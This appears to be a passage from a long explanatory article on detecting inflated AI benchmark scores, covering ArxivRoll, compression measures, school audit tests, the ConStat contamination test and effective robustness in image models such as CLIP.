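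Evaluators can also run a check that doesn't involve HumanEval, by comparing a model's scores on problems published before and after its training data ends. The type of problem stays the same, so a sudden drop in scores at that date is hard to explain by uneven skills. The later problems might be harder, but then models with later training data should also do worse on them.

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, present ArxivRoll, a system that builds a private test every six months from papers newly posted on the preprint server arXiv. They use each private test only once, then publish the questions.

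A program writes the questions from passages in papers, so the test needs no expert authors. The model must put shuffled sentences in order, fill in missing sentences, or pick the text that comes next. Each question has four options. The papers cover eight fields, from computer science to economics.

Liang and colleagues measure overestimation with what they call a rugged score. For a public benchmark score *P* and a private score *C* in the same field, it is

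2(*P* − *C*)/(*P* + *C*),

which is the gap divided by the average of the two scores. A model with 60 percent on the public benchmark and 30 percent on the private test gets 0.67, and a model with equal scores gets 0. They average this over fields and add a similar term for tests that have no counterpart in the other group. The public benchmarks include MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In a comparison of fourteen models, the scores ran from 0.48 to 1.41, and the highest belonged to the Qwen and Phi families.

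These numbers are hard to interpret as inflation because the formula includes no reference models. Putting a paper's sentences in order is much harder for models than answering an MMLU question, so even an uninflated model would get a positive score, and all fourteen models did.

A fitted line would correct for that, but not for answers that the scoring program can't read. Liang and colleagues limited each answer to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and required an exact match. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct picked the right continuation of a computer-science passage only 3.4 percent of the time. Guessing would give 25 percent, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 37.8 percent. A score so far below chance almost certainly comes from unreadable answers. For a model that scores 80 percent on the public benchmark, lowering the private score from 37.8 to 3.4 percent raises the rugged score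 from 0.72 to 1.84.

The same thing seems to have happened on the 2025 version of the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with 44.3 percent, but Google's stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.2 percent and DeepSeek-R1 scored zero. Both low-scoring models reason at length before they answer, so a short limit would probably cut them off.

The test's rankings agree fairly well with those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The rank correlations range from 0.61 to 0.76, depending on the type of question. When Liang and colleagues generated the computer-science questions 32 times from the same papers, Llama 3 8B's scores had a standard deviation of less than one point. The questions therefore seem to measure something real and stable for models that answer in the expected format.

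### Compression of new text

A comparison measure doesn't need questions at all. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a standard coding method can turn these probabilities into a compressed file. A token with probability *p* takes up about −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with probability 1/2 costs one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 costs ten. A model that predicts a text well needs few bits to store it. For a text of *T* characters,

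bits per character = −(1/*T*) × Σ log₂ *p*(token | earlier tokens),

where the sum runs over all the tokens. Models split text into tokens in different ways, and dividing by characters makes them comparable.

Huang and colleagues measured bits per character for 31 models on web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, using roughly 100 million characters of each. They used the newest text available, from the second half of 2023, to reduce the chance that a model had trained on it. The correlation between average bits per character and the average score on 12 benchmarks was −0.93, and the fitted line's predictions were off by about 3.1 points. Within each of the three subjects, the correlation was about −0.95.

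The text used to measure compression has to suit the benchmark. MMLU draws heavily on exams and textbooks, and its scores had a correlation of −0.89 with compression of web pages and −0.93 with compression of textbooks. Huang and colleagues found a much weaker relationship between mathematics benchmarks and compression of ordinary web pages.

New text contains no benchmark answers to remember and no multiple-choice format to practice. In principle, compression can therefore expose inflation that carries over from one test to another, including most of what a rebuilt test would miss. But it also picks up more differences that aren't inflation. For example, a model that has trained on many worked solutions may be better at solving problems without being better at predicting the text of research papers. Training compute, which some researchers use as a baseline, is even less closely related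 to what a benchmark measures. Compression also suits only base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, because that training makes them worse at predicting text in general.

Huang and colleagues therefore looked for separate evidence of exposure using Min-K% Prob. This method takes the 20 percent of tokens in a question to which the model assigned the lowest probability and averages their log probabilities. Even a good model usually assigns a low probability to a few tokens in a new text. If it doesn't, the text was probably in its training data.

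Min-K% Prob, which checks how probable a model finds the least expected tokens in a text, gave unusually high values for the three Qwen models left out of the mathematics fit. It did so on the training problems of GSM8K and on both the training and test problems of MATH, a set of competition problems. Developers may legitimately use a benchmark's published training problems, which counts here as training on the test task. Only training on the MATH test problems would be contamination. Because Min-K% Prob doesn't use benchmark scores, it independently supports the evidence from the models' position above the regression line. The same check found nothing unusual for the DeepSeek-Coder models, which also scored higher than predicted.

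Comparing Qwen's GSM8K score with its score on a rebuilt test, such as GSM1k, might have led to a different conclusion. Practice on GSM8K's training problems should also raise GSM1k scores, so most of that gain would not appear in the residual.

### A curve instead of a line

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the comparison for newer coding models, with more programming languages and a wider range of tasks. They found that the straight line fits badly. The relationship becomes straight only after taking the logarithm of the benchmark score, and then the correlation is −0.956. The score follows a curve of the form

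score = *A* × e^(−*b* × bits per character),

so an equal improvement in compression multiplies the score by the same factor instead of adding the same number of points. The typical error was 0.115 for the straight line and 0.057 for the logarithmic fit, although the second figure is on the logarithmic scale and so isn't strictly comparable. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier study saw only a stretch of the curve that is nearly straight.

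As with accuracies in percentage points, a straight line through curved data produces false inflation estimates. Suppose that no model's score is inflated, and that the score halves with every additional 0.1 bits per character:

| Bits per character | Benchmark score | Score a straight line predicts | Inflation estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 | 72 | +8 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 49 | −9 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 26 | −6 |
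| 0.6 | 10 | 3 | +7 |

The best model's score looks inflated by 8 points, and the middle two models' scores look too low. Yet the correlation for these four invented models is −0.96, about as strong as those Huang and colleagues reported. A strong correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that the line has the right shape. Plotting the residuals is a better check, because here it shows that they are positive at both ends and negative in between.

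Xuyang and colleagues also tried to remove the effect of answer format. Base models often leave a function empty or write a placeholder, so they fail tasks they might have been able to do. The team briefly fine-tuned every model on 4,995 examples in the benchmarks' format. They drew the examples from public code of the kind such models have already seen, to teach the format without adding knowledge. On one benchmark, StarCoder2-3B's empty answers fell from 136 to 1.

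Some weak models then rose toward the curve, including two of Meta's CodeLlama models, while some strong ones fell toward it. Xuyang and colleagues attribute the falls to the loss of an advantage from earlier exposure to instructions or benchmark-like patterns. That is plausible, but further training can also damage a model's abilities, and a fall toward the curve doesn't show which happened. The rises are easier to explain, and they suggest that part of the original distance came from how the models answered rather than from their ability.

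### Audit tests in education

Education researchers faced the same problem decades earlier. When test scores determine which students graduate or how officials judge a school, teachers have reason to prepare students for that test. To check whether rising scores reflect learning, researchers compare them with scores on an audit test, which covers similar skills but has no consequences for the students who take it. In the United States, the audit test is usually the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which is given to a sample of students in each state.

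The best-known case is Texas, where scores on the state test rose so fast in the 1990s that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared those gains with the state's results on NAEP. Texas fourth-graders had improved more in mathematics on NAEP than the national average, but less than on the state test. Eighth-graders had not improved more than the national average. The gap between white students and students of color was shrinking quickly on the state test, but on NAEP it was larger and growing slightly.

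Texas published each year's test afterward and wrote new questions for the next, but the format and content stayed very similar, so students could prepare without seeing the questions in advance. Teachers reported spending large amounts of class time preparing students for the test. In AI terms, this looks more like training on the test task than like contamination, although Klein and colleagues note that some schools had also cheated.

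Similarly, Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test between 1992 and 1994 but slipped slightly on NAEP. The testing researcher Daniel Koretz told Education Week (2008) that NAEP had shown the state gains to be "bogus". *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (Jacob, 2007) found considerable inflation in several states with quite different tests.

School audits have an advantage over most comparisons of AI models because a state's students take both the state test and NAEP repeatedly, which lets researchers compare gains. Klein and colleagues argue that any lack of effort on NAEP, which has no consequences for students, should lower scores by about the same amount each year and so leave the gains unaffected. An AI model usually has only one score on each test, so its expected score has to come from other models, which may differ from it in ways unrelated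 to inflation.

Even so, a difference in gains doesn't prove inflation. The state may have taught its own curriculum well, and NAEP may not cover all of it. Inflation doesn't rule out real progress either. Students can do well on NAEP while their gains on the state test overstate how much they improved, just as Phi-2 could solve many new problems and still have an inflated GSM8K score. Only months before the Texas report, another team at RAND, the research organization that produced it, had praised the state's NAEP results. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* treated the two reports as directly conflicting. The reports did disagree about how much Texas had improved on NAEP, but good NAEP results are compatible with inflated gains on the state test.

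Audit results can also be noisy. In a much larger comparison, *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) analyzed 750 state trends between 2009 and 2024. On average, state scores rose 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years. After correcting for measurement error, they estimate a correlation of 0.74 to 0.83 between the two trends. But they also estimate that real change accounts for only 45 percent of the variance in measured NAEP trends and 49 to 61 percent in measured state trends. Errors of that size would reduce the correlation between the measured trends to about 0.39. With this much noise, an average over hundreds of trends can reveal inflation that could not be established for a single state.

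One alternative is to put the audit questions inside the main test, so the same students answer both kinds on the same day. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports three pilot studies of this design in mathematics. The audit questions worked as expected in many cases, despite biases that made inflation harder to detect. A benchmark that mixes published and held-out questions of equal difficulty uses a similar design.

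The table shows what a negative residual could mean for each comparison measure. A residual is negative when the result on that measure is worse than the benchmark predicts. For the audit test, the results are gains over time.

| Comparison measure | What a negative residual could mean | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt test, such as GSM1k | The model has seen the questions or close copies, or its developer picked the version with the best benchmark score | Practice on similar problems raises both scores and goes unnoticed |
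| New questions in the same subject, such as LiveCodeBench | Any of the above, training on the test task, or weakness at the new kind of problem | The new problems differ in style and difficulty |
| One-use test from new papers, such as ArxivRoll | Any of the above, or answers that the scoring program cannot read | The task is far from the public benchmarks, and the rugged score makes no allowance for difficulty |
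| Compression of new text | Almost any inflation of the benchmark score, or training that improves problem-solving more than text prediction | A fit with the wrong shape creates false residuals, and the method suits only base models |
| Low-stakes audit test in schools | Teaching to the test, cheating, or progress on material that the audit test leaves out | Measured gains are too noisy to judge a single state |

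## How is a residual turned into a test for contamination?

A model can do worse than expected on a comparison test by chance, because each test has a limited number of questions and different reference models would give a slightly different line. The GSM1k study reported drops of up to 8 points, but Dekoninck and colleagues point out that it included no statistical test of them. Their method, ConStat, estimates how far a benchmark score is inflated and calculates how likely chance would be to produce an estimate that large. It needs only the models' results on each question, so outsiders can use it without seeing the training data.

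### What counts as contamination

Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination as inflated scores, whatever the cause, rather than as overlap between the benchmark and the training data. One reason is that a model trained on much of the internet has seen examples of almost every task, so it is unclear how much similarity to the benchmark should count as contamination. Another is that outsiders rarely have the training data. A developer can also fool methods that look for memorized text by training on reworded questions. To fool the researchers' test, ConStat, the developer would have to raise the comparison score as well, and a gain that carries over to other tests is usually a real improvement.

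### Matching percentiles

The five-model example fitted a line through pairs of scores. ConStat matches percentiles instead. Let F_ref(*x*) be the share of reference models that score *x* or less on the comparison test, and F_D the same for the benchmark. The expected benchmark score of a model with comparison score *x* is then

H(*x*) = F_D⁻¹(F_ref(*x*)).

In words, find the model's percentile among the reference models on the comparison test, then look up the benchmark score at the same percentile. The inflation estimate for a model *M* is

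δ = S_D(*M*) − H(S_ref(*M*)),

where S_D and S_ref are its scores on the benchmark and the comparison test. In the earlier example of a model that scored 72 percent on the benchmark, 60 percent on the comparison test is at the same percentile as 37 percent on the benchmark, so H(60) = 37 and δ = 72 − 37 = 35.

In practice, ConStat sorts the two lists of reference scores separately and pairs the lowest with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. Suppose two tests are equally hard and five reference models have these invented scores:

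| Reference model | Comparison test | Benchmark | Benchmark score at the same rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| 2 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| 5 | 80 | 70 | 80 |

Scatter flattens the least-squares line through the actual pairs to benchmark = 0.8 × comparison + 12. For a new model that scores 80 on both tests, the line predicts 76, which gives a false inflation estimate of 4 points. Matching by rank predicts 80, which gives an estimate of zero.

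When Dekoninck and colleagues simulated an uninflated model that was better than most of the reference models, the test gave too many small p-values without sorting.

Sorting discards the information about which model earned which score. Even if the two rankings were unrelated, the sorted scores would form a neat rising curve. A good fit after sorting is therefore no evidence that the tests measure the same ability, which only the original pairs of scores can show.

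The sorted pairs give a handful of points, and ConStat draws a smooth curve near them with a smoothing spline. If *c*ₖ and *b*ₖ are the *k*-th lowest scores on the comparison test and the benchmark, the spline is the curve H that minimizes

Σ (*b*ₖ − H(*c*ₖ))² + λ ∫ H″(*x*)² d*x*.

The sum grows when the curve misses the points, and the integral grows when the curve bends. A large λ gives a nearly straight line, while a small λ gives a curve that follows every point. ConStat sets λ by generalized cross-validation, which estimates how well each candidate curve would predict points left out of the fit. This lets the curve bend where a straight line would produce false residuals.

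The reference set had 20 models from Meta, Microsoft, Google, Mistral and others, plus an artificial model that guesses at random. The random guesser anchors the low end of the curve and cannot have seen the questions. It mattered most in a simulation with only five reference models of similar ability, where the spline overfit a short stretch of the curve without it.

*MathArena* (2025) used the same idea with human competitors in place of reference models. It compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 versions of AIME, the American high-school mathematics competition. A model that matched a given percentile of the human competitors in 2025 should match about the same percentile in 2024. Many models did better on the 2024 questions than this predicts, often by 10 to 20 points, and QwQ-32B-Preview by about 40. A line based on human scores avoids the problem of contaminated reference models,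 but it is reliable only if a year that was harder for people was also harder for models.

### From an estimate to a p-value

ConStat uses bootstrapping to estimate how much δ depends on chance. It draws a new set of questions at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, does the same with the reference models, then refits the curve and recalculates δ. It repeats this many times and reports the average δ as its estimate, with the spread of the values showing how uncertain that estimate is.

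Mistral 7B's score on GSM8K has an estimated inflation of 8.25 points when the comparison test consists of new questions in the same style. The 95 percent lower bound is 4.48 points. ConStat gets this bound by doubling the estimate and subtracting the value that only 5 percent of the bootstrap results exceed, here about 12.0:

2 × 8.25 − 12.0 ≈ 4.5.

The p-value is 0.15 percent, which is the share of bootstrap results above 16.5, twice the estimate of 8.25 points. Those results are more than 8.25 points above the bootstrap average, so an estimate that far above a true value of zero should be about as rare.

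A small p-value means that the gap would probably remain with other questions and other reference models. It doesn't mean that the gap is unusual among ordinary models, which may do better on one test than the other for reasons unrelated to inflation. The tested model always had the same ability on both tests, so the simulations didn't cover this possibility.

Nor does a large p-value show that a score is free of inflation. On GSM8K, the lower bound is typically 4 to 5 points below the estimate when the comparison uses new questions, so ConStat would usually miss 3 points of real inflation. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, raise this problem for contamination tests in general. For tests that look for exposure itself, they estimate the smallest share of exposed questions that an auditor can expect to detect as

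2.486/(*e*√*m*),

where *m* is the number of questions and *e* is the average difference between seen and unseen questions on the detector, in standard deviations. The formula assumes a 5 percent false-alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of detection. With 1,000 questions and *e* = 0.5, the smallest detectable share is about 16 percent. In their own trials, however, the formula was unreliable when it called for only a few questions.

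Shihab and colleagues also stress that inflation differs from the share of questions a model has seen. If a model can solve half of a benchmark unaided and has memorized a random tenth of it, its score rises by 5 points. A model that can solve 95 percent unaided and has memorized the whole benchmark also gains 5 points.

### Rewordings, new questions and other benchmarks

Dekoninck and colleagues ran ConStat on four benchmarks. Besides GSM8K and MMLU, they used ARC-Challenge, which has multiple-choice science questions, and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text. They distinguish three types of contamination, depending on the comparison test:

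| Their term | Comparison test | What a positive δ suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax-specific | The benchmark's own questions, reworded by GPT-4 Turbo | Part of the score depends on the exact wording |
| Sample-specific | About 1,000 new questions per benchmark, written by GPT-4 Turbo in the same style | Part of the score does not carry over to new questions of the same kind |
| Benchmark-specific | A different benchmark for the same task, such as MathQA for GSM8K | Part of the score does not carry over to another test |

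They consider a syntax-specific result the most serious, because it suggests the model memorized the questions word for word. A benchmark-specific result is the least serious and the hardest to interpret, since even small differences between two benchmarks can affect scores.

Rewording can itself make questions harder. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) describes Xiao and Cheng's reanalysis of ConStat's data, in which even clean models scored about 21 points lower on HellaSwag after rewording. Subtracting the reworded score from the original would have made all of those models look badly inflated. Comparing a model with reference models removes the part of the drop that is common to all of them.

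A more basic weakness is that models that have memorized a question often still answer it correctly when it is reworded. Opoku and Banahene trained four small models on 100 GSM8K questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on those questions and by 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen, so comparing the two would show a gap of only about 6 points. They estimate that rewording hides 76 percent of the effect, with a 95 percent interval from 50 to 113 percent.

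The problem was worse on ARC when the rewording left the answer options unchanged. One model gained 49 points on the leaked questions and 51 on the reworded ones, so there was no drop to detect. When the options were reworded as well, the gain on unseen versions fell to about 20 points, averaged over four training runs. ConStat also rewords the options, so it should catch some of this memorization.

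*MathConstruct* (2025), a benchmark of olympiad-style mathematics problems, checked its scores by testing models on reworded questions. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 4.0 ± 3.6 points higher on the original wording, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the 12 models tested. *MathConstruct* took the similar scores as a sign of minimal contamination. They are better evidence that the models did not depend on the exact wording, because much of the effect of a leak can survive rewording.

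### Models contaminated on purpose

To validate ConStat, Dekoninck and colleagues needed models whose inflation they knew. They split each benchmark randomly in half and fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Phi-2 on only one half. Random halves should be equally hard, so the difference between a model's scores on them shows how much it gained from seeing the questions. They varied the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the other training material. They trained some models on the original questions and others on reworded ones.

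ConStat was tested on 61 of 70 trained models, after nine were excluded because their training had ended at a sudden rise in error. It counted a model as contaminated if the p-value was below 5 percent. With reworded questions, it detected contamination in 89.1 percent of the 46 models that had trained on the original wording, and with new questions, in 98.4 percent of all 61.

Older methods, which look for signs that a model has seen the text, did worse. The best of them found 84.8 and 70.5 percent, and it needed known clean questions to set its threshold. The only older method that worked without such questions found 21.7 and 16.4 percent.

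The estimated and true effects also agreed closely across the 61 models, with an r² of 0.94. The table gives some of the GSM8K results.

| Model and training | Score on the leaked half | True effect | δ from reworded questions | δ from new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, five passes over the original questions | 92.1 | 79.4 | 40.4 | 82.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, five passes over reworded questions | 64.6 | 50.4 | −6.8 | 55.7 |
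| Llama 2 7B, one pass over the original questions | 25.2 | 7.9 | 5.4 | 11.9 |
| Phi-2, one pass, mixed with other training data | 59.8 | 12.1 | 4.3 | 16.5 |
| Phi-2, five passes at a low learning rate | 60.1 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

The results for Llama 2 7B show how a developer could evade a test based on rewording. The model gained 50 points from training on leaked questions that had been reworded, but its δ from reworded questions was negative. New questions exposed the inflation, though they overestimated it by about 5 points. Even the version trained on the original wording lost only about half of its inflation when the questions were reworded.

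The only model ConStat missed was Phi-2 with the low learning rate, which had a small true effect. Small effects matter most for public models, whose estimated inflation is usually below 10 points. Only four of the 18 GSM8K models had a true effect that small, and ConStat detected three of them using new questions. The high detection rate comes mostly from models with far more inflation.

The GSM8K estimates from new questions were also too high, exceeding the true effect for 17 of the 18 models and by an average of 3.6 points across all 18. This is possibly because training on half of GSM8K also gave the models practice in its style, which helped more on the other half than on GPT-4 Turbo's questions. The difference between the halves would leave out that gain, while ConStat would count it as inflation.

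None of the 61 models was free of leaked questions, so these experiments can't measure how often the test based on new questions would wrongly flag a clean model. The evidence on false alarms comes mainly from the simulations, where ConStat's p-values were well calibrated, while simpler tests failed when the relationship between the two scores was curved or the reference models were noisy.

### Results for public models

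In 2024, Dekoninck and colleagues applied ConStat to about 50 public models. They tested each reference model against the others and removed Mistral 7B from the reference set because of its results. These are some of the significant effects they found with new questions:

| Model | Benchmark | Score | δ | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 39.0 | 8.3 | 4.5 |
| Mistral 7B | HellaSwag | 83.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
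| Llama 3 70B | ARC | 69.0 | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | HellaSwag | 86.5 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Llama 2 70B, instruction-tuned | HellaSwag | 85.6 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Yi-34B | ARC | 64.0 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| Yi-34B | HellaSwag | 86.2 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| Qwen1.5 4B, instruction-tuned | GSM8K | 6.5 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| Experiment26-7B | GSM8K | 74.5 | 7.6 | 3.2 |

Most of the effects are small compared with the scores. Llama 3 70B would still score about 61 percent on ARC without the estimated inflation. Qwen1.5 4B is an exception because the curve predicts that it would score only about 1 percent on GSM8K. With reworded questions, no reference model showed significant inflation after a correction for the number of tests.

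The result for Llama 2 on HellaSwag has separate support, because Meta had reported contamination there. The result for Mistral 7B on GSM8K does too, because Mistral's models tended to do worse on the human-written GSM1k than on GSM8K.

Some of the other estimates may reflect GPT-4 Turbo's style of writing questions more than contamination. The full results include base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Llama 3 70B's estimate on ARC is +7.6 for the base model but −1.9 for the tuned version, and on HellaSwag the estimates are +3.1 and −2.8. The tuned version starts from the base model, so it has had the same exposure to any leaked questions. Either tuning removed the advantage, or base models do relatively badly on questions written by a chatbot.

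The HellaSwag results support the second explanation. Nearly all the base models have positive estimates on this benchmark, including Falcon 7B at 3.0 points and Llama 2 13B at 2.6, while most instruction-tuned models have negative ones. An estimate of 3 points for a base model is therefore weak evidence of a leak. Yi-34B's estimate of 6.5 points is the highest of any base model and is harder to dismiss.

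Experiment26-7B was one of the three top-ranked models of its size on the Open LLM Leaderboard. All three had about 7 points of inflation on GSM8K when compared with new questions, and 29 or 30 points when compared with MathQA. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that selection could explain this, because the leaderboard had thousands of models and developers often merged existing models and kept the settings that gave the best benchmark scores.

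### Phi-2 and the 39-point gap

Among the reference models, Phi-2 showed the largest effect, on GSM8K with MathQA as the comparison test. It scored 58.9 percent on GSM8K, but its MathQA score predicted only 19.4 percent, so δ was 39.5 points. The p-value was below 0.01 percent, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

If leaked questions had caused the gap, Phi-2 should also have done much worse on new questions in the style of GSM8K. But δ was −0.3 with those questions and 1.2 with reworded ones, and neither value is significantly different from zero.

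A smaller leak is still possible. Phi-2 scored 6.3 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, or 3.4 with a second prompt, and ConStat's margin of error is nearly 5 points. Phi-2 also seems to do unusually well on GPT-4 Turbo's questions, with estimates of −5 to −6 on ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, which could hide some inflation on GSM8K. Even the full 6.3-point drop would account for only about a sixth of the 39 points.

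Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that most of the gap comes from the answer format. On GSM8K, a model can write out its reasoning before answering, but in their MathQA test it had to choose an option immediately. Phi-2 is small and its training focused on reasoning, so it may be able to solve some problems only by writing out the steps.

Other models fit this explanation. InternLM2-Math-7B, a model trained for mathematics, had an effect of 39.4 points against MathQA but −0.9 against new questions. Across all models tested, estimates against MathQA ranged from −31 to +49 points. Effects of tens of points are therefore common for this pair of tests, although ConStat gives some of them very small p-values.

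Training on many problems like those in GSM8K could also have contributed, since it would help more on new questions in the same style than on multiple-choice ones. Researchers could separate this from the effect of the format by letting the models write out their reasoning on MathQA and measuring how much of the gap remains.

### Contaminated without seeing the test?

Under ConStat's definition, Phi-2 is contaminated on GSM8K when the comparison test is MathQA, even if it never saw a GSM8K question. ConStat finds no sign of contamination when the comparison test consists of new GSM8K-style questions. The result therefore depends on the model, the comparison test and the reference models, and can't be read as a fact about the model's training.

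The definition does capture what most users of a benchmark care about, which is whether a model's score will carry over to other work. Exposure to the questions doesn't always affect that. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* reports experiments with models of up to 1.6 billion parameters. Even when a model had seen test questions 144 times, enough further training data could make it forget them. Under a definition based on training data, that model would still count as contaminated, although its score was no longer inflated.

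*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the field has no unified definition of contamination. Many readers will take "contaminated" to mean that a developer trained on the test, but a positive δ can have other causes, such as the answer format. It is safer to report a positive δ as inflation relative to a named comparison test, and to call a model contaminated only when there is evidence about its training data.

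*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists similar limits, including that ConStat needs a defensible reference and that its evidence is statistical rather than causal. To measure the effect of a leak, we would need to compare the model with a copy that had never seen the questions. ConStat uses other models and other questions in place of that copy. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* that these substitutes may differ in ways unrelated to the leak.

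They propose that developers insert some test questions into the training data on purpose, chosen at random, and leave others out. Comparing the two groups shows what memorization looks like in that particular model. The developer can then estimate, for every other question, the probability *P*_mem that the model saw it in training, and the probability *P*_right that it would have answered correctly anyway. The corrected score is the average over all questions of

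*P*_mem × *P*_right + (1 − *P*_mem) × *y*,

where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For example, a correct answer with *P*_mem = 0.9 and *P*_right = 0.4 counts as 0.46 instead of 1.

Wei and colleagues tested this on two models trained in the same way, except that one was also trained on test questions, so they knew the uninflated scores. Ten inserted examples were enough to calibrate the estimates of memorization. The estimates were almost perfect for questions the model had been trained on at least 64 times, but little better than guessing for questions it had been trained on once.

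Only a developer can use this method, because it has to begin before training. It also corrects only for leaked questions. If a developer trained many versions of a model and published the one with the best benchmark score, the correction would not remove the resulting inflation, but ConStat could still detect it.

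## Does a model above the line have ability the benchmark missed?

ConStat looks for benchmark scores that are too high. People usually think a model above the line, like Model A in the five-model example, has ability the benchmark missed. The most thorough tests of this idea come from image classification, where researchers were trying to build models above the line.

### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) wanted robust models, which stay accurate when the images differ from those in the original test. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* argues that accuracy on the new images alone is a poor measure of robustness. It compares a model that scores 80 percent on the original test and 75 percent on the new one with a model that scores 90 and 76 percent. The second model does slightly better on the new images, but it loses 14 points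 between the tests, while the first loses only 5.

Taori and colleagues therefore subtract the accuracy that the line predicts. They introduced the term effective robustness for the remainder, which is the model's residual. The line comes from a logit-scale fit to ordinary models only. For ImageNet and its rebuilt version, Andreassen and colleagues obtained

logit(new) = 0.92 × logit(original) − 0.49.

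A model that scores 76 percent on ImageNet has a logit of 1.15. The line predicts a logit of 0.57 on the rebuilt test, or 64 percent accuracy. If the model actually scores 67 percent, its effective robustness is +3 points.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, including 86 whose developers had tried to make them more robust, for example by training on altered images. These techniques gave little or no advantage on most tests made of unaltered photographs. On the rebuilt ImageNet, the largest gains above the line among accurate models were 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 points, all from models trained on far more data than usual. But one model trained on 300 times the usual number of images fell 0.23 points below the line.

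A model can also move above the line by losing accuracy on both tests, if it loses less on the new test than the line predicts. Taori and colleagues found this when they took short runs of video frames and scored each model on the frame it handled worst. Models trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to cause mistakes, were on average 6.7 points above the line. But among networks of one common design, ResNet-50, this training lowered accuracy on the worst frames by 8.5 points on average. Taori and colleagues therefore also report the change in accuracy on the new test, and count a technique as useful only if it improves both that accuracy and the model's position relative to the line.

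The way the new test was built can also put a model above the line. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while stronger models gain at least 8 points on ImageNet-A for each extra point on ImageNet. Taori and colleagues fitted two lines that meet at ResNet-50. A single straight line would have put the best models well above it, even though they followed the same pattern as other strong models.

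### CLIP and the case for missed ability

In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, an image model that was much further above the line. It learned from pictures and the text that accompanied them on the internet by picking out which of 32,768 pieces of text belonged to a given image. On a benchmark, it is given the names of the classes and chooses the one that fits each image best. This is called zero-shot classification because the model doesn't train on the benchmark's own examples. CLIP matched the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labeled training images, and it closed up to 75 percent of the usual gap between benchmark accuracy and accuracy on harder tests.

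OpenAI suggested that the gap exists because ordinary models "cheat", like a student who prepares for an exam by studying only past papers. CLIP hadn't been trained for ImageNet, so its score there should be a better guide to how it does elsewhere. OpenAI tested this by training a simple classifier on CLIP's internal features, using ImageNet's training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy on seven other datasets didn't improve.

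This is the best evidence that a model above the line can have ability the benchmark missed. The underlying features were the same before and after, so the 10 points came from training on ImageNet, not from a better general ability to recognize images. CLIP's earlier ImageNet score therefore understated its ability relative to models that had already been trained on ImageNet.

Andreassen and colleagues found classifiers above the line that correctly classified a tenth of the images every other model missed. These 237 images came from 198 different classes, and the researchers saw no pattern when they looked through them. An advantage spread this widely is unlikely to come from one narrow skill.

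But CLIP's position relative to the line depends on how the other models were trained. The line was fitted to models trained on ImageNet, and CLIP stood out partly because it had not trained on that dataset. Andreassen and colleagues tested a model trained on Google's private collection of labeled images, without CLIP's method of matching images to text. When used zero-shot, that model had about the same effective robustness as CLIP, though its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower. CLIP also did poorly on some tasks, reading only 88 percent of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.75 percent for people, and doing little better than guessing when it had to count objects.

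### Which test is the original?

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that changing the original test can reverse which models have the advantage. They trained CLIP models on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned images, and compared them with models trained on ImageNet, using the rebuilt ImageNet as the new test. With ImageNet as the original test, the line for the YFCC models was mostly above the line for the ImageNet models. They then made another original test from YFCC images held out of training, using the captions to assign classes. With this original test, the line for the ImageNet models was mostly higher.

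Models tend to do best on images like those they trained on. When the original test comes from another group's training data, a model's score on it is low for its ability, and the line then predicts too little for the new test. These invented scores show the effect for four equally robust models:

| Model | Trained on | Test A | Test B | New test | Residual using A | Residual using B | Residual using both |
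|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collection A | 80 | 60 | 60 | 0 | +20 | 0 |
| 2 | Collection A | 70 | 50 | 50 | 0 | +20 | 0 |
| 3 | Collection B | 60 | 80 | 60 | +20 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Collection B | 50 | 70 | 50 | +20 | 0 | 0 |

The residuals using test A come from the line through the models trained on collection A, which is new = A − 20. Those using test B come from the line through the other two models, new = B − 20. Each pair looks 20 points better than the other pair's line predicts. If we use both tests as predictors, a single formula fits all four models:

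new = 0.5 × A + 0.5 × B − 10.

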